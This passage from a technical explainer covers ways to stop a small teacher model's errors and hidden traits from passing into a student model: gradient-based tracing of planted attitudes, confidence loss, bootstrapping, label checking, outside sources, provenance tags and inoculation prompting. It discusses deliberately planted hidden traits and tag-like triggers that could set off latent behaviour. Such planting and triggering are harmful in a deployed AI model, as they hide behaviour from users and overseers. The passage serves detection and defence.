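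Rosser and colleagues went further in November 2026 with GradDiff, a method for identifying a trait that nobody has named in advance. GradDiff uses gradients, which describe how training on an example would change a model. Two examples that read alike can still change the model in different ways. The researchers tested the method on a case where they already knew the trait, comparing answers from a teacher with a planted attitude to answers from a teacher without it.

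Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) reports the results, but it is a machine-written summary, so the details deserve some caution. The four planted attitudes concerned Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. GradDiff described the data's distinguishing features as US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These are good clues, though someone who read only "British spelling" would still have to guess that the teacher admired the country. A similar activation-based method gave vaguer descriptions.

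Once the trait was known, a companion method called SwapMagic picked out the examples that contributed most to it. With 1% of the affected answers replaced by clean ones, the share of the student's responses that mentioned the subject changed as follows.

| How the researchers chose the answers to replace | Responses that mentioned the subject |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
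| By asking a language model | 54% |
| With SwapMagic | 31% |

If these figures hold up, most of the trait's influence came from a small part of the data, and a person or even a model reading the data would have missed most of that part. Replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them, as in the experiments with blackmail and date confusion.

The test was easy, and Rosser and colleagues regard it as unrealistically favourable. Teacher and student were both Gemma 3 12B, and hidden traits pass most readily when the two are the same model. Every affected answer was also paired with a clean one, but a developer investigating a real habit would have no such pairs unless a second teacher answered all the same prompts. The methods were slow and expensive even with models of this size, and no one has tried them with a small teacher and a much larger student.

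### Letting the student overrule its teacher

Some remedies don't require anyone to identify a trait. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used is meant for teachers whose mistakes the student could have avoided. Let w be the teacher's soft label, s the student's own probabilities, and ŝ the student's current answer turned into a hard label. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(w, s) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat{s}, s)$$

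The first term pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's, and the second makes the student more confident in its existing predictions. Cross-entropy is a weighted sum over the label's probabilities, so using both terms is the same as training on a blend of the two labels, (1 − α)w + αŝ.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.3. The student's hard label is "no", which puts zero on "yes". With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the blended label for "yes" is

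$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.2$$

Ordinary training would have pulled the student's prediction from 0.3 up towards 0.8 and probably changed its answer, but the confidence loss pulls it down to 0.2. At this setting, even a teacher label of 1 would raise the blended label only to 0.25, so it would always favor the student's answer when the two models disagree. For this reason, α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student can first learn the task from the teacher's labels.

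This method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap. However, it reinforces the student's answer just as strongly when that answer is wrong. If the right answer above was "yes", the loss has entrenched a mistake that the teacher's label would have corrected. That fits the results for smaller students, which did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it, since they had less knowledge of their own.

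The method also assumes a task with few possible answers. Burns and colleagues set the threshold for "yes" so that exactly half of each batch fell above it, which makes sense only because they had balanced their datasets. It isn't obvious how to set such a threshold for a caption or a worked solution.

### Climbing in small steps

Another of their methods, bootstrapping, is the chain of intermediate-sized models that improved their results in chess.

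Whether this helps depends on how PGR changes with the gap between the models. Imagine a teacher that scores 20, two intermediate models that could reach 40 and 60 with true labels, and a final student that could reach 80. If a big jump recovers 10% of the gap and a small one 40%, as could happen in chess, the results are

- in one jump: 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 26
- in three steps: 28, then 40.8, then about 56.5.

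Now suppose a big jump recovers 50% and a small one only 20%. This is closer to the language tasks, where larger students recovered more. One big jump gives 50, while three small ones give 24, then 31.2, then about 41.

In the chess experiments, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate model sizes and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas it had levelled off when students were trained directly on the small teacher's moves. The gains were small on the language tasks, and there were none on reward modelling.

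Reward modelling did improve when the researchers trained the student further on the text of the conversations, without the raters' preferences, before using any of the teacher's labels. This presumably made it easier for the student to learn the relevant distinctions from poor labels. When they also stopped training at the best moment, which requires true labels to identify, the results reached the level of the other two tasks.

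### Checking the labels

The most common remedy is to check the teacher's labels and train only on those that pass. The researchers who did this with a small teacher's mathematics solutions had an answer key. Without one, the checker is usually another model, which also makes mistakes.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good an imperfect checker has to be. Take a task with two possible answers and a teacher that is wrong on a share p of the examples. The checker keeps a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The student then sees right labels in proportion to (1 − p)φ and wrong ones in proportion to pψ. Right labels are in the majority as long as

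$$p < p^{*} = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

A checker that keeps 80% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones has a threshold of 0.8, meaning it keeps more right labels than wrong ones as long as fewer than 80% of the original labels are wrong. If 700 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it keeps 240 right ones and 140 wrong ones, and the student can learn the task. If 850 are wrong, it keeps 120 right ones and 170 wrong ones, and the student learns the opposite of the task. Feng and colleagues prove that for a simple linear student with unlimited data, accuracy drops from 100% to zero when the share of wrong labels crosses the threshold. With finite data, the change is more gradual, but it was still abrupt in their simulations.

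Only the ratio ψ/φ matters here, so a strict checker can work better than a lenient one. A checker that keeps half of the right labels and 10% of the wrong ones has a threshold of 0.83, compared with 0.61 for one that keeps 95% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. This may be why selecting a Llama 2 model's news summaries with the stronger Llama 3 gave worse results than selecting them with Llama 2 itself.

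A model's candidate answers usually include one worth selecting. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices (a set of numbers that characterises each matrix). Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. Among 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices. But the candidate that the network rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%, so the network often produced a good answer without rating it highest.

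The threshold has a serious limitation for small teachers, because the theory assumes that every example is equally likely to have a wrong label. The earlier teacher that marks every email with an attachment as spam may be right 80% of the time over the whole mailbox, well within any threshold. But it is always wrong on harmless emails with attachments, so a checker can only pass on wrong labels for them or none at all. Selection can't produce correct examples that the teacher never wrote, so the developer needs another source for them.

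### Adding a second source where the first one fails

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, analyse a procedure that brings in such a source. In each round,

1. the current model tries each prompt several times, and a checker keeps a good answer if there is one
2. an outside source answers the prompts on which every attempt failed
3. the developer adds both sets of answers to the data so far and trains the next model.

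The outside source can be very poor. It only has to be right on some fixed share β of the prompts it receives, and nobody has to know which ones. If β is 0.1, a list of 1,000 unsolved prompts shrinks to 900 after one round, 810 after two and about 42 after thirty, provided the model retains what it has learned. To reach an error rate of at most ε, with the weight on the outside answers set equal to ε, the theorem requires this many rounds:

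$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon) + 2}{\beta} + 1$$

For an error rate of 5%, the theorem requires 58 rounds if the source is right 10% of the time and 13 if it is right half the time. It also requires many attempts per prompt, about 174 with 10,000 prompts and β = 0.1. These are worst-case guarantees, and a developer would hope to need far fewer rounds and attempts.

For the result to apply, β has to hold for every set of prompts the source might receive, including the hard ones left over from earlier rounds. Almost any model is right more than 10% of the time overall, but a fixed small model that makes systematic errors still fails this condition, because once the list contains only prompts that it always gets wrong, its β is zero and progress stops. People or a model with different weaknesses could keep the process going.

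The procedure also needs a checker that is never wrong, which is realistic for arithmetic or code with good tests but not for essays. In their experiments, Amin and colleagues got better models from a limited labelling effort by focusing it on the prompts that were hardest for the current model. This approach probably helps even without a perfect checker, so a developer with a small budget for human labels could use it on the hardest prompts and leave the small teacher to label the rest.

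### Marking what a machine wrote

A developer can tell the student which labels are machine-made instead of removing them. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier tried this in *Tagged Back-Translation* (2019) on back-translation, which pairs machine-made inputs with real sentences as targets. Other researchers had found that slightly garbling the machine-made inputs helped, and attributed this to the added variety. Caswell and colleagues suspected that it helped only because the student could then tell which inputs were artificial, so they put a special token in front of each one instead. This worked as well as garbling for English to German and better for English to Romanian.

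The tag lets the student learn to treat machine-written and human-written input differently. Human-written sentences have no tag, so what the student learned from machine text should not affect how it handles them.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues later applied a similar idea to pretraining in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put each page's web address before its text, then finished with ordinary training so that the model would also work without addresses. Using a third less data, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well as a conventionally trained one. An address identifies a website but doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the page, so this is only indirect evidence that labelling text by origin would keep a small teacher's faults contained.

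A tag can also separate two sources of answers in fine-tuning. *How to reduce capability degradation from off model SFT* describes an attempt to train out a planted behaviour with another model's answers without losing the student's abilities. Half of the examples pair ordinary questions with answers from Llama 3 8B. The other half put a tag before the question and use the original model's answers. This is meant to remove the unwanted behaviour from untagged conversations and preserve the abilities in tagged ones. However, the behaviour may survive in tagged conversations too, since the tagged examples come from the model that had it.

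Inoculation prompting serves the same purpose through an instruction. If a teacher apologises too much, the developer adds an instruction such as "Apologise constantly" to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. The instruction can then account for the apologies, so training is less likely to make the student apologetic in general. *Shifting the Gradient* offers some support for this explanation. It finds that the instruction makes text that shows the trait easier for the model to predict, as expected if the instruction accounts for the trait, although the exact mechanism remains unclear.

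The developer has to know the trait to write the instruction, whereas a tag needs only a record of where each label came from, so it is better suited to faults that nobody has noticed yet. Both methods can fail. OpenAI rewarded goblin metaphors only under the Nerdy prompt, but the metaphors spread to conversations without it. Even when a trait doesn't spread this way, it remains in the model's parameters, and a user who happens to write something like the tag may trigger it.

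### What each remedy requires

All of these methods involve training the student again or differently. Beyond that, they ask for quite different things.

| Method | True labels | Another model or source | Access to the student's internals | Records of provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | A few, to check that it helps | No | Output probabilities only | No |
| Bootstrapping | A few, to check that it helps | Models of intermediate size | No | No |
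| Verification | An answer key, or enough to test the checker | A checker, if there is no key | No | No |
| Adding a second source | A reliable way to check answers | A source that can answer the hard prompts | No | No |
| Replacing a teacher's answers | No, but the trait must be known | A teacher without the trait | No | Which teacher answered which prompt |
| GradDiff | No | A clean teacher's answers for comparison | Gradients | Which teacher wrote which set |
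| Tags | No | No | No | Which labels a model wrote |

A few hundred true labels can show whether the confidence loss is correcting the teacher's errors or reinforcing the student's own, and they provide estimates of φ and ψ for a checker. They are most useful if some come from the rare or difficult inputs where a small teacher is likely to be consistently wrong, because a random sample may contain very few of those.

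It is easy to record which annotator wrote each label while the labels are being written, and hard to reconstruct this later. If a developer mixes the output of three annotators in one file without such records, the tracing methods above may show that one of them influenced the student, but not which labels it wrote. The developer then can't tag that annotator's labels or have another model redo them, and may have to relabel everything.
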